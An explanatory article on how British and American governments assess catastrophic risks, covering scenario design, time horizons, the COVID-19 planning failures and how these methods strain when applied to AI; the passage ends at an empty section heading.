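# How governments assess catastrophic risks, and how their methods apply to AI and other new technologies

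## What public catastrophic risk assessments are

A public catastrophic risk assessment is a published official study of disasters that could severely harm a country or the world. Governments write some and commission others from research bodies. Typical subjects are pandemics, nuclear war, floods, national power cuts and large cyber attacks. For each one, the authors describe what could happen and judge, as far as the evidence allows, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Some authors then rank the results. British and American assessments now also cover artificial intelligence (AI), which suits this method less well than floods do.

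### Why governments write them

Governments make these assessments mainly to plan for emergencies. No government can predict which disaster will come next, but many disasters do similar damage. A storm, a flood and an act of sabotage can all leave a hospital without electricity. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) describes preparing for such common consequences, whatever their cause, with general capabilities such as national stockpiles and expert response teams. Planners can measure those capabilities against a written scenario. In the British pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill, so a water company can start to work out how it would keep running through long staff absences.

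Assessments also help people set priorities. Money spent on flood walls cannot be spent on vaccines, and an official can compare the two needs more easily if the assessment uses the same scales for both.

Local responders then adapt the national assessment to their own areas. England has 38 Local Resilience Forums, partnerships of emergency services, local authorities and health providers that each produce a local risk register. Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, which has land below sea level, prioritises river and coastal flood protection. London's priorities include safety in high-rise housing and the resilience of the financial system. Three days after the 2026 national register came out, Gwent Prepared, which covers part of south-east Wales, recommended it in *UK 2026 National Risk Register Published* (2026) as an aid to awareness and planning.

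The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 because it wanted a comprehensive assessment for policymakers and emergency planners, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). The act also requires a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test that strategy, so the assessment is meant to inform later decisions.

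### Three questions about any risk

Specialists have had trouble defining "risk". Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define the term. After four years, the committee gave up and advised authors to choose their own definition and explain it.

Kaplan had already offered one that many analysts still use. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis consists of the answers to three questions:

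1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

One set of answers makes a "triplet": a scenario s, its probability p and a measure of its damage x. Kaplan's later illustration was a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01% and consequences of $100,000 in losses, two injuries, environmental problems and a damaged reputation. A full analysis lists a triplet for every scenario the analysts can think of, and Kaplan and Garrick define the risk R as that whole list:

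R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

They objected to the common definition of risk as probability *times* consequence, and preferred probability *and* consequence. Suppose that one kind of accident has a 10% chance each year of killing ten people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million. Multiplying gives an average of one death a year for both, but hardly anyone would prepare for them in the same way. Keeping the triplets separate preserves this difference, which matters a great deal for catastrophic risks.

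Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents, objected that no list of scenarios can be complete, and they worried about the scenarios the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed adding a category, "other", for every scenario missing from the list. Analysts would then have to estimate the probability of that category and support their estimate with evidence, including the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. Kaplan and Garrick added that the objection alone cannot settle whether to build reactors, because the alternatives also have consequences that nobody has foreseen.

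That reply is correct but incomplete, because the gap can be larger on one side than the other. Someone comparing a familiar technology with an unfamiliar one has good reason to put more probability into "other" for the unfamiliar one, and much of the disagreement about new technologies is about how much more.

### The usual sequence

ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, sets out a procedure for answering such questions, with stages of identification, analysis and evaluation. In identification, assessors find and describe the risks. In analysis, they estimate likelihood and consequences. In evaluation, they compare the results with a standard of what is tolerable and decide which risks need action.

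Kaplan and Garrick's three questions cover only the analysis of risk. Evaluation also requires a view about which risks people are willing to bear, and in exchange for what. A common tool for evaluation is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and consequence along the other. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, gives the example that an organisation using the grid might decide to always treat any risk with the highest scores on both scales.

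The International Risk Governance Council's framework divides the work differently. It starts with a "preassessment", in which officials frame the problem and scan for new dangers, and it includes communication with the public at every stage. Willis and colleagues place their study mostly in the council's preassessment and appraisal stages, and leave the later stages, where a society judges how serious and how tolerable each risk is, to future work. British officials go further through these stages and publish a risk matrix.

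### The basic terms, with a river flood as the example

On its *National Risk Register* website, the UK Government separates non-malicious risks, such as accidents and natural hazards, from malicious threats. British planners would call a river that could burst its banks a hazard, but a saboteur who might breach the embankment a threat. The distinction affects how officials sort their lists. The 2026 register has an entry for the failure of water infrastructure and a new, separate entry for a cyber attack on it. American usage is looser. Willis and colleagues write of "accidental threats" from AI, which a British planner would probably call hazards.

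The risk a hazard poses depends on what is exposed to it and what safeguards are in place. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of crossing the ocean, which is much more dangerous in a rowing boat than in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. A river that floods an empty meadow every winter poses little risk, but the risk grows if a town is built there. Safeguards reduce the risk, and Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as one of them, because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger from it. This is also a fair argument for publishing risk assessments.

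Planners need a specific scenario to assess flood risk precisely. The British scenario for river flooding describes a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. Likelihood is the chance that this scenario happens at least once within a stated period. It means little without both the scenario and the period, because some kind of flood is nearly certain somewhere in the country, and even a rare flood is more likely over fifty years than over five.

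Consequence is the harm the scenario would do: deaths, ruined homes, lost trade, weeks without power. British documents call it impact.

Vulnerability is how easily the people or systems in the water's path come to harm. Two neighbouring streets can flood to the same depth but suffer very different levels of harm. An older person who cannot walk far has trouble getting out. A tenant may have no right to fit a door barrier or raise the power sockets, and a poor household may not be able to afford to. The UK Government warns in its guide against treating vulnerability as a fixed label, because it depends on the emergency. People in high-rise flats are at little risk from a river flood, but a heatwave can put them in difficulty even if they don't think of themselves as vulnerable.

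A flood is also an acute risk, a discrete event that calls for an emergency response. Climate change is a chronic risk, one that builds up over decades, and it makes floods worse. About 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding, and the Environment Agency estimates that climate change could raise the number to 8 million by 2050. The British government assesses acute and chronic risks in separate documents.

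### Three assessments

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, covers acute risks. It is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document prepared by the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. The COVID-19 Inquiry has released one older edition of the classified document, the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019). The register has 95 entries (87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios), with separate scores for likelihood and impact. Panels from industry, academia, charities and local bodies challenge the assessments before publication. The register is meant for people who plan for emergencies in businesses, voluntary groups and public services, but the government leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of it. Specialist agencies provide more detail, as the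 UK Health Security Agency does for health risks in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025).

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published by the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science in July 2025, followed a different method. The government calls it its first bespoke assessment of medium- to long-term risks. It lists 26 risks under seven themes, from biodiversity loss to the use and capability of AI, and analyses all but end-to-end encryption, whose entry has only a note that the analysis is under review. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* found that the usual probabilistic assessment works less well for systemic problems that last for years, so it relied instead on literature reviews, workshops about possible futures and a mapping of how the risks affect one another. It is meant for much the same readers as the register, with more emphasis on policymakers. It also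 includes a workshop exercise in which a group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and works out their combined effects over the next twenty years. One worked example combines AI-designed ransomware with a shortage of people who have the skills to defend against it.

The American *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* looks at harm to the whole world and covers far fewer subjects. The Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate and the Federal Emergency Management Agency requested it to meet the 2022 act. Willis, Narayanan and 17 colleagues wrote it at a federally funded research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for the department. They reviewed unclassified literature and did not collect new data. The assessment covers six hazards and threats: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, abrupt and extreme climate change, supervolcanoes, and collisions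 with asteroids or comets. For each, they summarise the causes, the possible consequences, the quality of the evidence, how the risk is likely to change over the next decade, and ways to reduce it. They estimate likelihood only where they think it feasible. Their findings do not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion.

### Why a new technology strains the sequence

The definition of risk can cover new technologies. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies Kaplan and Garrick's scheme to AI almost unchanged, defining risk as the combination of the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse and the severity of their outcomes. The difficulty is in identifying those events and estimating their likelihood and severity.

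Hydrologists have measured rivers for generations, and geologists can find ancient supereruptions in the rock, but AI has not yet caused a global catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count. Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a measure of a state of knowledge, and they think it is needed precisely when data is scarce. Willis and colleagues are more doubtful. They would have low confidence in any probability for risks this new or poorly understood, even one from a structured survey of experts, and they chose not to make such numbers their main product. The two positions are close, since a Bayesian like Kaplan would also report a very wide range when the evidence is thin. They differ over whether such a range is useful to an official with a budget.

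The technology also changes while analysts are assessing it. A river changes little from one year to the next, but an AI system may have a more capable successor before an assessment of it is published. The British assessment describes even its long-term analysis as a snapshot.

Criminals, unlike floods, also adapt to defences. When one weak point is fixed, they look for another. The likelihood of an attack therefore depends partly on what defenders have recently done, and past frequency may be a poor guide to the future. Because attackers adapt, officials assess malicious risks over a shorter period than natural ones. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* warns that fast-moving technology lets criminals keep finding new kinds of illicit activity. AI adds to the problem by automating cyber attacks, which lets less skilled people attempt them.

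Risks from new technologies are also harder to evaluate because the technologies have benefits. An asteroid impact benefits nobody, so governments only have to decide how far to reduce the danger and how much to spend. For AI, Willis and colleagues use the idea of net risk, which is the risk that remains after counting the technology's benefits and the steps taken to make it safer. Biotechnology raises the same difficulty because advances that could help someone design a pathogen come from the same science that produces vaccines.

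## Choosing which risks to assess and over what period

Before officials can estimate the chance of a flood, they have to decide whether to include floods in the assessment, how severe a flood must be to count, how many years ahead to look, and when to repeat the work. These decisions get less attention than the scores, but they determine much of the result. A risk that nobody lists never gets a score, and a danger that is likely to arrive in ten years has little effect on a two-year estimate.

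Which risks a government assesses, and over what period, depends mostly on what the assessment is for. An official who stocks emergency warehouses needs to know about events that are specific enough to plan for and likely to come soon enough to justify the money. A legislator who wants to know whether civilization is in danger needs a longer view and can accept vaguer descriptions. British officials built their national assessment around emergency planning, while the US Congress asked mainly about harm to civilization as a whole.

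### What the US Congress asked for

Congress made most of these decisions itself in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The Act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of a large defence bill, and its text is now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code.

The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale. It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Some scholars would also call a permanent collapse of civilization existential, but under the act a collapse that left survivors would only be catastrophic. Neither definition specifies a number of deaths or a sum of money, so assessors have to judge what counts as significant.

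A third definition, of "global catastrophic and existential threats", has a lower threshold. It covers anything that could cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, which federal law defines by its importance to the United States. Read literally, the definition could include a threat to the American power grid alone. Willis and colleagues considered only harm on a worldwide scale.

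Congress's examples of these threats were nuclear war, serious worldwide pandemics, supereruptions, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt and extreme climate change, and deliberate or accidental dangers from "the use and development of emerging technologies". The last phrase covers an accident in a laboratory as well as an attack with a finished product. AI is the only one of the six subjects in Willis and colleagues' study that Congress did not name.

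An open category makes sense in a law that may run for decades, because nobody in 2022 could know which technologies would be dangerous in 2040. But someone has to decide which technologies to include. The act does not define when a technology counts as emerging or how much evidence of danger is enough, so two careful teams could choose different technologies and both comply.

Each report to Congress must contain:

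1. expert estimates of the cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately;
2. analyses of the most concerning individual threats, with their uncertainties;
3. a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones;
4. technical assessments of the risks and explanations for lay readers;
5. an account of what limits the assessment and how to overcome those limits;
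6. a forecast, in words and numbers, of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years, and why;
7. proposals for assessing the risk better on an ongoing basis;
8. recommendations for new legislation, where appropriate.

The Secretary of Homeland Security can add other matters. Because the "most concerning" threats are distinguished from the comprehensive list, assessors can record an unlikely danger without having to study it at length.

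### An odd condition

Congress wanted separate estimates for each of the most concerning threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but it attached no such condition to the cumulative estimate for all of them. This is odd, because the cumulative estimate depends on the separate ones. Suppose experts agree that all the older threats together have a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe within 30 years, but their estimates for AI range from 0.1% to 20%. The total then ranges from about 2% to about 22%, and nearly all of that range comes from AI, the one threat without a credible estimate.

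Asking for the total still has some merit. Experts can judge it directly, and a legislator may learn from even a very wide range that the risk is not negligible. Congress also required the Secretary to explain what limits the assessment "both cumulatively and for particular threats", so it evidently expected difficulties with the total too. But the law does not exempt an assessor who thinks that no credible total exists. This is in some tension with Willis and colleagues' decision not to make probabilities their main product.

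### Thirty years ahead, every ten years

The first report was due within a year of the act, by 23 December 2023, and RAND's study came out in 2024. Further reports are due every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033.

The ten-year timetable does no harm for supervolcanoes, but AI changes much faster. Congress passed the act within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, and any description of AI systems from that time is already out of date. The law sets no other deadline, though the department may report sooner and could suggest doing so in its required proposals for ongoing assessment.

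The 30-year horizon has a clearer benefit, because it brings in dangers that would look negligible over two or five years and gives a government time to do something about them. However, experts on AI can't describe most of those years with confidence. The ten-year forecast partly makes up for this, since it covers the direction of the risk over a period that people can discuss more concretely.

### The plan for when prevention fails

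The act's second half, on emergency planning, has a lower threshold and covers disasters that don't threaten the world. The U.S. Code defines a "catastrophic incident" as a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption in an area. The Secretary must add an annex to each federal interagency operational plan, with a strategy for providing food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation, health services and public safety.

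Congress also set the assumptions behind the strategy. Planners must assume that the catastrophe has disabled several levels of critical infrastructure and has left state, local and tribal governments equally affected or largely unable to function. They must also assume that the armed forces cannot help much, perhaps because they are fighting a war. Planners don't need to know which catastrophe has happened or how likely it was, so the annex is more useful than a probability would be for dealing with an unfamiliar technology, at least where the damage consists of failed services.

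The timetable is weaker because the U.S. Code sets no deadline for the annex, and the later deadlines all depend on it. The head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year of the annex being in place, and a report to Congress must follow within a year of the exercise.

### The British threshold

British officials set their threshold at serious harm to the country rather than to the world. A flood in one large urban area can qualify, even though no river flood could set back civilization. This lower threshold is the main reason the British register has 95 entries while the American study has six subjects.

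A lower threshold gives local planners more to work with, but the list tends to grow. In 2021 the former national security adviser Lord Ricketts told a House of Lords committee that the 2020 register listed 38 risks and was not much of a guide to priorities. Another witness, David Blagden, suggested that officials add entries or broaden the categories because they do not want an event to prove them wrong.

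The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) is the most thorough public criticism of these choices. The committee heard 85 witnesses and read a restricted version of the National Security Risk Assessment. It concluded that the assessment was too long to be useful and that trying to be exhaustive hampered planning. The register has since more than doubled in length.

### The argument over two years

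At the time of the inquiry, officials judged the likelihood of every risk over the next two years. The 2017 register had looked five years ahead. Roger Hargreaves, who directed the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment, defended the shorter period. He said officials could give a more nuanced account of a risk over a short period because its direction becomes less certain further into the future.

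Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Other witnesses complained that the two-year period hid slow problems and rare events. The committee agreed and also found a bias against unlikely but severe risks. It noted that the likelihood of many such risks is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, warned that people focus too much on likelihood and forget that some very rare events are too damaging to ignore.

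A House of Lords committee took the April 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull, an Icelandic volcano, as a sign that the British risk assessment process handled unlikely risks from overseas badly. Because of worries about ash in aircraft engines, 300 airports in 12 European countries closed, which affected seven million passengers and cost airlines $1.7 billion.

An assessment should cover at least the time needed to prepare for the risk, even if a longer period makes the estimate less accurate. Hargreaves is right that a short period makes the estimate easier to defend, but officials also use the assessment to decide what to prepare, and some preparations take longer than two years. A government that needs five years to build a vaccine factory or train inspectors gains little from an accurate two-year forecast.

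COVID-19 shows that assessing risks over a longer period is not enough. The UK's 2017 risk register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for emerging infectious diseases, a group that included new coronaviruses. Officials scored the likelihood of each over five years at four out of five. They estimated between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths for influenza, but only up to 100 for emerging diseases. By 18 November 2021, COVID-19 had killed 166,730 people in the UK. Despite the high likelihood score for emerging diseases, the government had prepared mainly for influenza, and Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, called its attention to flu "monomaniacal".

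### Vulnerability and the missing links between risks

The committee also objected that the assessment dealt with causes one at a time and neglected vulnerability. Several witnesses wanted officials to start instead with the services people depend on and where those services could fail. Jim Hall, an infrastructure researcher, described work in which 40% of the failures tested in the electricity system led to failures in other infrastructure. He also said that about 15% of the country's homes are at risk of flooding, but 60% depend on infrastructure that is itself at risk.

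Vulnerability studies are particularly attractive for new technologies. An analyst can find out which hospitals would lose power if a control system failed, without first estimating the chance that an AI-assisted attacker will cause the failure. But these studies may miss some harms, because they look for where known systems could break, and a new technology may cause harm by a route nobody has thought to examine.

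Secrecy makes gaps in the list harder to find. The House of Lords committee thought the government kept too much of the assessment from the people who would have to respond to a disaster. Of the industry witnesses, only a hospitality trade association had discussed risk with central government.

### The government's reply

The Cabinet Office published its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* in March 2022. The government accepted many of the committee's points, though often in a weaker form. Officials had already begun reviewing their method with help from outside engineers, whose proposals appear in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*.

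| Subject | The committee's recommendation | The government's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Five years for all risks, plus a 15-year assessment for chronic, unlikely, unpredictable and very serious ones | Up to five years where appropriate, with two years as the limit for malicious risks |
| Updating | Every year, and more often for fast-changing risks | A "live" process, with continuous updates according to need |
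| Chronic risks | A 15-year assessment alongside the usual one | Separate treatment, with a method of their own |
| Vulnerability | A second matrix that sets impact against vulnerability | A promise to consider a closer focus on vulnerability and to show how existing assessments allow for it |
| Scenarios | Several for risks that can take different forms, and some in which one failure leads to another | Several where they would reduce uncertainty and call for a different response, plus exercises on linked risks |

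In its reply, the government did not take up the 15-year assessment, but it promised a separate study of long-term trends, such as ageing and digital technology, and of how they might change existing risks or create new ones. A committee of officials already met every quarter to review the outlook for the following six months.

Some of these promises have changed the published assessments. Officials now assess non-malicious risks over five years and malicious ones over two. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* of 2025 covers long-running problems separately, and the 2026 register includes eight linked scenarios. Officials now update at least the classified assessment continuously, rather than every two years. The public still sees dated editions, so an outside planner may be using a judgement that officials have since revised.

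The Cabinet Office said it used a shorter period for malicious risks because the uncertainty becomes "unacceptably high" beyond two years. That is reasonable, but it makes flood and terrorism scores harder to compare, because they cover different lengths of time. The shorter period also applies to the threats that new technology may change most. If a tool will make an attack much easier in four years, a two-year estimate can be correct and still give no warning of it.

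### A technology that is neither sudden nor slow

Separating acute from chronic risks means that officials do not have to give a single likelihood score to a process that is already under way, but the split assumes that a risk is either an event or a gradual decline. AI may not fit either category. It could cause a discrete disaster, such as a power grid failure, but it could also change what criminals can do within a year or two, with no single event for emergency services to respond to. The British government lists the use and capability of AI as a chronic risk. This allows a broad discussion, but the method for chronic risks suits problems that unfold over decades. Acute risks get more frequent attention, but officials need an event to describe before they can list one.

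Technologies that mainly make other dangers worse are also hard to classify. AI help with designing a pathogen belongs under biological attack, and AI help with writing malicious software belongs under cyber attack. In the British system each risk has a lead department, so several departments may each raise their estimates slightly without anyone adding up the total increase. A separate entry for AI would bring the evidence together, but assessors could then count the same attack twice.

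A risk estimate for the next five years normally treats those years as roughly alike. But a dangerous AI ability may be absent in the first year and cheap to obtain by the fifth, and a single figure doesn't show that change. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, suggested to the House of Lords committee that officials should also judge a risk's "velocity", or how fast it can go from unlikely to likely. They called the failure to recognise this speed "a significant blind spot".

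Faster updates help, but they also need regular deadlines. Gideon Henderson, then chief scientific adviser at the environment department, told the committee that continuous review is necessary but that a regular deadline forces people to stop and act. For a fast-moving technology, it would make sense to set a fixed date for reassessment and agree to reassess earlier if certain evidence appears, such as a test showing that a model has dangerous abilities. The fixed date ensures that someone reviews the risk even when nothing dramatic has happened.

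### The Lords return to the subject in 2026

A new House of Lords committee examined national resilience more broadly and published its conclusions on 16 November 2026. The House of Lords' *Are we ready?* (2026) describes the UK as underprepared and the government as apparently complacent. Its main criticism of planning, also made in 2021, is that most plans deal with one emergency, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, and not with several at once or with one that sets off another. The committee's announcement, the UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), also calls for regular stress tests across sectors and a cabinet minister with sole responsibility for resilience.

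The government had promised exercises on linked risks in 2022, so the criticism suggests slow progress. It applies more to the plans than to the assessment, which now includes linked scenarios, but these achieve little if the departments that would have to cooperate never rehearse them.

According to *Are we ready?* (Williams, 2026), the committee wants the classified assessment, the public register, departmental plans and national exercises all to test connected risks and hybrid threats, in which a hostile state combines methods such as cyber attacks and sabotage. The commentary comes from SAMI, a consultancy that has worked with the Cabinet Office on this kind of testing and so has an interest in seeing more of it.

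Williams also reports a recommendation that the government add emerging threats to the national assessments, plans and exercises once it has identified them, rather than treat them as distant or hypothetical. It should then adapt its preparations as each threat develops. This would allow a risk to be listed before anyone can score it well, which is probably the right order for AI. Officials would still have to decide when a worrying prediction has become an identified threat. Congress left American assessors with much the same decision when it wrote "emerging technologies" into law.

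## Writing the scenario that will be scored

Once a risk is on the list, someone has to describe a particular version of it to score. "A pandemic" is too general, because some pandemics kill far more people than others. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, an online list of the register's entries, the likelihood and consequence scores both apply to one version, the reasonable worst-case scenario. Rewriting that scenario can change both scores even when the underlying risk has not changed.

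When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% in any year, based on three pandemics in the 20th century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. But the 3% covers pandemics of every severity, and one that kills 750,000 people in the UK would be rarer. Anyone who combined the two figures would overestimate the chance of a pandemic that deadly. The briefing appears in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024), the fullest account of how a badly chosen scenario can mislead a government.

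### The parts of a scenario

A usable scenario has six parts. For a river flood they might be:

- Initiating event: what starts the emergency, such as days of heavy rain. This part also settles whether the risk is a hazard or a threat, and so which assessment period applies.
- Pathway: the steps from that event to the harm. The river bursts its banks, water reaches a substation and a hospital loses power.
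- Scale: how many people, places and services the flood affects.
- Duration: how long the harm lasts, which may be longer than the event, since the power can stay off after the water has gone.
- Assumed response: what people do to limit the harm, and how well it works.
- Variations: other versions that would need different preparations. The Royal Academy of Engineering suggests varying a flood's depth, its length, whether it hits a city or the countryside, and what else it sets off, such as landslides.

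A death toll means little unless the reader knows whether anyone in the scenario tried to reduce it. The assumed response is still the easiest part to leave out, because a description of a disaster can seem complete without it.

### What makes a worst case "reasonable"

The UK Government defines a reasonable worst-case scenario as the worst plausible version of a risk, after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The aim is to keep preparations proportionate. A government using such a scenario would build flood walls higher than the most likely flood requires, but would not attempt the impossible task of protecting against the worst flood imaginable.

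The department that leads on a risk writes the scenario after consulting other bodies, and usually also leads the planning for that emergency. This gives the work to the people who know the subject best, but it also gives them a reason to avoid scenarios their department can't handle, since writing one would show that its own planning falls short.

Outsiders are supposed to correct for this. Independent expert groups reviewed the 2019 assessment only after it was finished, when it was late to point out a missing scenario. By July 2025, the UK government (2025) had set up five standing expert groups to question the assumptions behind the assessments, and it planned three more. The inquiry also wanted "red teams" of people from outside government to attack the reasoning behind plans. Ministers gave the task of developing these teams to a government body, the Government Office for Science.

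Requiring a scenario to be "reasonable" creates a difficulty, because its author must judge which versions are too unlikely to include before anyone scores the likelihood of the version that remains. In 2014 and 2016, officials excluded scenarios with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. In 2019 the cut-off was 1 in 100,000 over one to two years, which is a similar annual rate.

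Some judgement of this kind is unavoidable, but the cut-off leaves the author a lot of freedom. One department might choose a version of its risk with a 1 in 50 chance, and another a version with a 1 in 5,000 chance. Both are well above the limit and could be called reasonable. The second department's risk would look rarer and more destructive, partly because its authors were more pessimistic. A new technology has no record to show which versions are highly unlikely, so an author may also exclude versions that merely seem strange.

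### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

From 2005 until COVID-19 arrived, British officials consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. They had only two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in people, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry compared three editions of them:

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
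| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, 30 million ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths, 2,000 to 10,000 casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, 32.8 million ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 casualties |

The 2016 influenza scenario, released in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza* (2023), describes a new flu virus that spreads steadily from person to person, with up to a fifth of workers absent for two or three weeks at the peak. Its chart shows an upper and a lower range beside the main estimate. These ranges cover how large an influenza pandemic might be, but not pandemics caused by other diseases.

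The Department of Health based the smaller scenario only on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. It did so even though its expert committee on dangerous pathogens had warned in 2013 that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of another emerging infection beyond calling one "likely" and "probable". SARS never spread well enough to cause a pandemic, so planners had no reason to prepare for a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza.

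COVID-19 was that disease. By November 2021 it had killed more than 800 times as many people in the UK as the 2019 scenario for emerging infections had assumed, but only about a fifth as many as the influenza scenario had. The UK had planned for a bigger disaster than COVID-19, but the response it had planned was different from the one COVID-19 needed.

Officials assumed no countermeasures in the influenza scenario, because their effect would depend on the virus. In the emerging disease scenario, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Nobody had written a scenario in which a disease reached pandemic scale and the government tried to stop it, so nobody had worked out how much testing, tracing and isolation that would take. Nobody had assessed the harm such measures might do, either. In April 2022 a government board on pandemic preparedness called this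 a significant gap, noting that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

Hancock told the inquiry that assuming nothing could be done was a failure of "doctrine". Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, partly agreed. He thought the government had given too little attention to stopping a pandemic, but that it was also sensible to plan for the case where everything else fails. Whitty's view seems right. An unmitigated scenario shows the full size of the danger and doesn't give credit to measures that may not work. But it does damage when it is the only scenario, because readers start to see its deaths as inevitable.

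Several people had foreseen the problem. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, worried that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction. Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the assessment inconsistently when making decisions about prevention. He repeated the point twice in 2014 and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In 2017 the board in charge of the next assessment said that supporting decisions about prevention was admirable, but it did not want this to reduce "the agility of the document".

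Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment from 2016 to 2020, gave the main defence. She said that nobody can plan for everything, so the system relied on general capabilities that people could adapt quickly, and that her unit did not have the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity is a fair reason not to write five scenarios for each of the more than 130 risks the unit had to assess in 2019, but a much weaker reason not to write a second one for a pandemic, which officials had ranked as the top risk for over a decade.

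The inquiry found that SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had made a larger coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. It therefore rejected the claim by some government bodies that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and called the missing scenario a "fundamental error". The inquiry had the benefit of hindsight, and it accepted that experts across the Western world had considered influenza the greatest danger, a view it still holds. But officials could have avoided the error without predicting COVID-19, by asking what they would do if a new disease other than influenza spread the way influenza does.

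Between 2008 and 2019, officials also repeatedly wrote in the risk assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan but received only interim plans by two public health agencies, and it was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

### What the government accepted

The inquiry identified five flaws. Officials relied on a single scenario, planned to cope with a disease rather than prevent its spread, overlooked how one emergency (or the response to it) can cause others, neglected long-term risks and vulnerable people, and did not connect the assessment to what the country could do. The inquiry recommended a new approach to correct all five, including a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

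In its January 2025 reply, the UK government (2025) broadly agreed. It said that assessments should not rest on one worst case, and that its guidance already required departments to produce several scenarios. Where versions of a risk need very different preparations, the classified assessment presents them separately. Officials also promised to state their assumptions more clearly. But they kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general capabilities, so most of the extra scenarios inform the assessment but are not scored separately. In July 2025 the government announced a review of its methods, to start late that year, that would consider how to make the additional scenarios more prominent.

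The pandemic scenario itself had already changed. An extract that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released from the classified assessment of 2022 describes a pandemic with no assumed route of transmission. Half the population falls ill, 4% of those with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% die. For a population of 67 million, the arithmetic is:

- 67 million × 50% = 33.5 million people ill
- 33.5 million × 4% = 1.34 million in hospital
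- 33.5 million × 2.5% = about 840,000 deaths

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* quotes the same totals from the 2025 register. The old influenza figures come from the same proportions, since 820,000 is 2.5% of 32.8 million and 750,000 is 2.5% of 30 million. So officials have barely changed the size of the imagined disaster, and the main difference is that they no longer assume what causes it.

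In the guide to the 2026 register, the UK Government calls the cause "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. The scenario still has half the population falling ill, though the true share could be higher or lower, according to the guide. It also says that demand for health and social care would be much greater for several years. Officials give the scenario the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. A separate entry covers smaller outbreaks of emerging diseases, such as Ebola.

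This is a clear improvement, but the scenario still assumes a respiratory disease. In the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office described a "respiratory pandemic with an unassumed transmission route", although "respiratory" largely implies a route. The 2025 version was also respiratory, and still unmitigated. Specialist work covers a wider range of diseases. The health department is planning separately for those that spread through the air, by mouth, by contact, through blood or sex, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. UKHSA writes its own worst case for each health risk, and Pulse Today describes separate ones for influenza and a new coronavirus.

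More scenarios also mean more chances for confusion. According to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, the agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic over five years above 25%, while the register gives disease X a 5–25% chance over the same period. The two bodies may disagree, or the agency may have scored a less deadly pandemic, and readers can tell which only by comparing the scenarios.

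### The engineers' review

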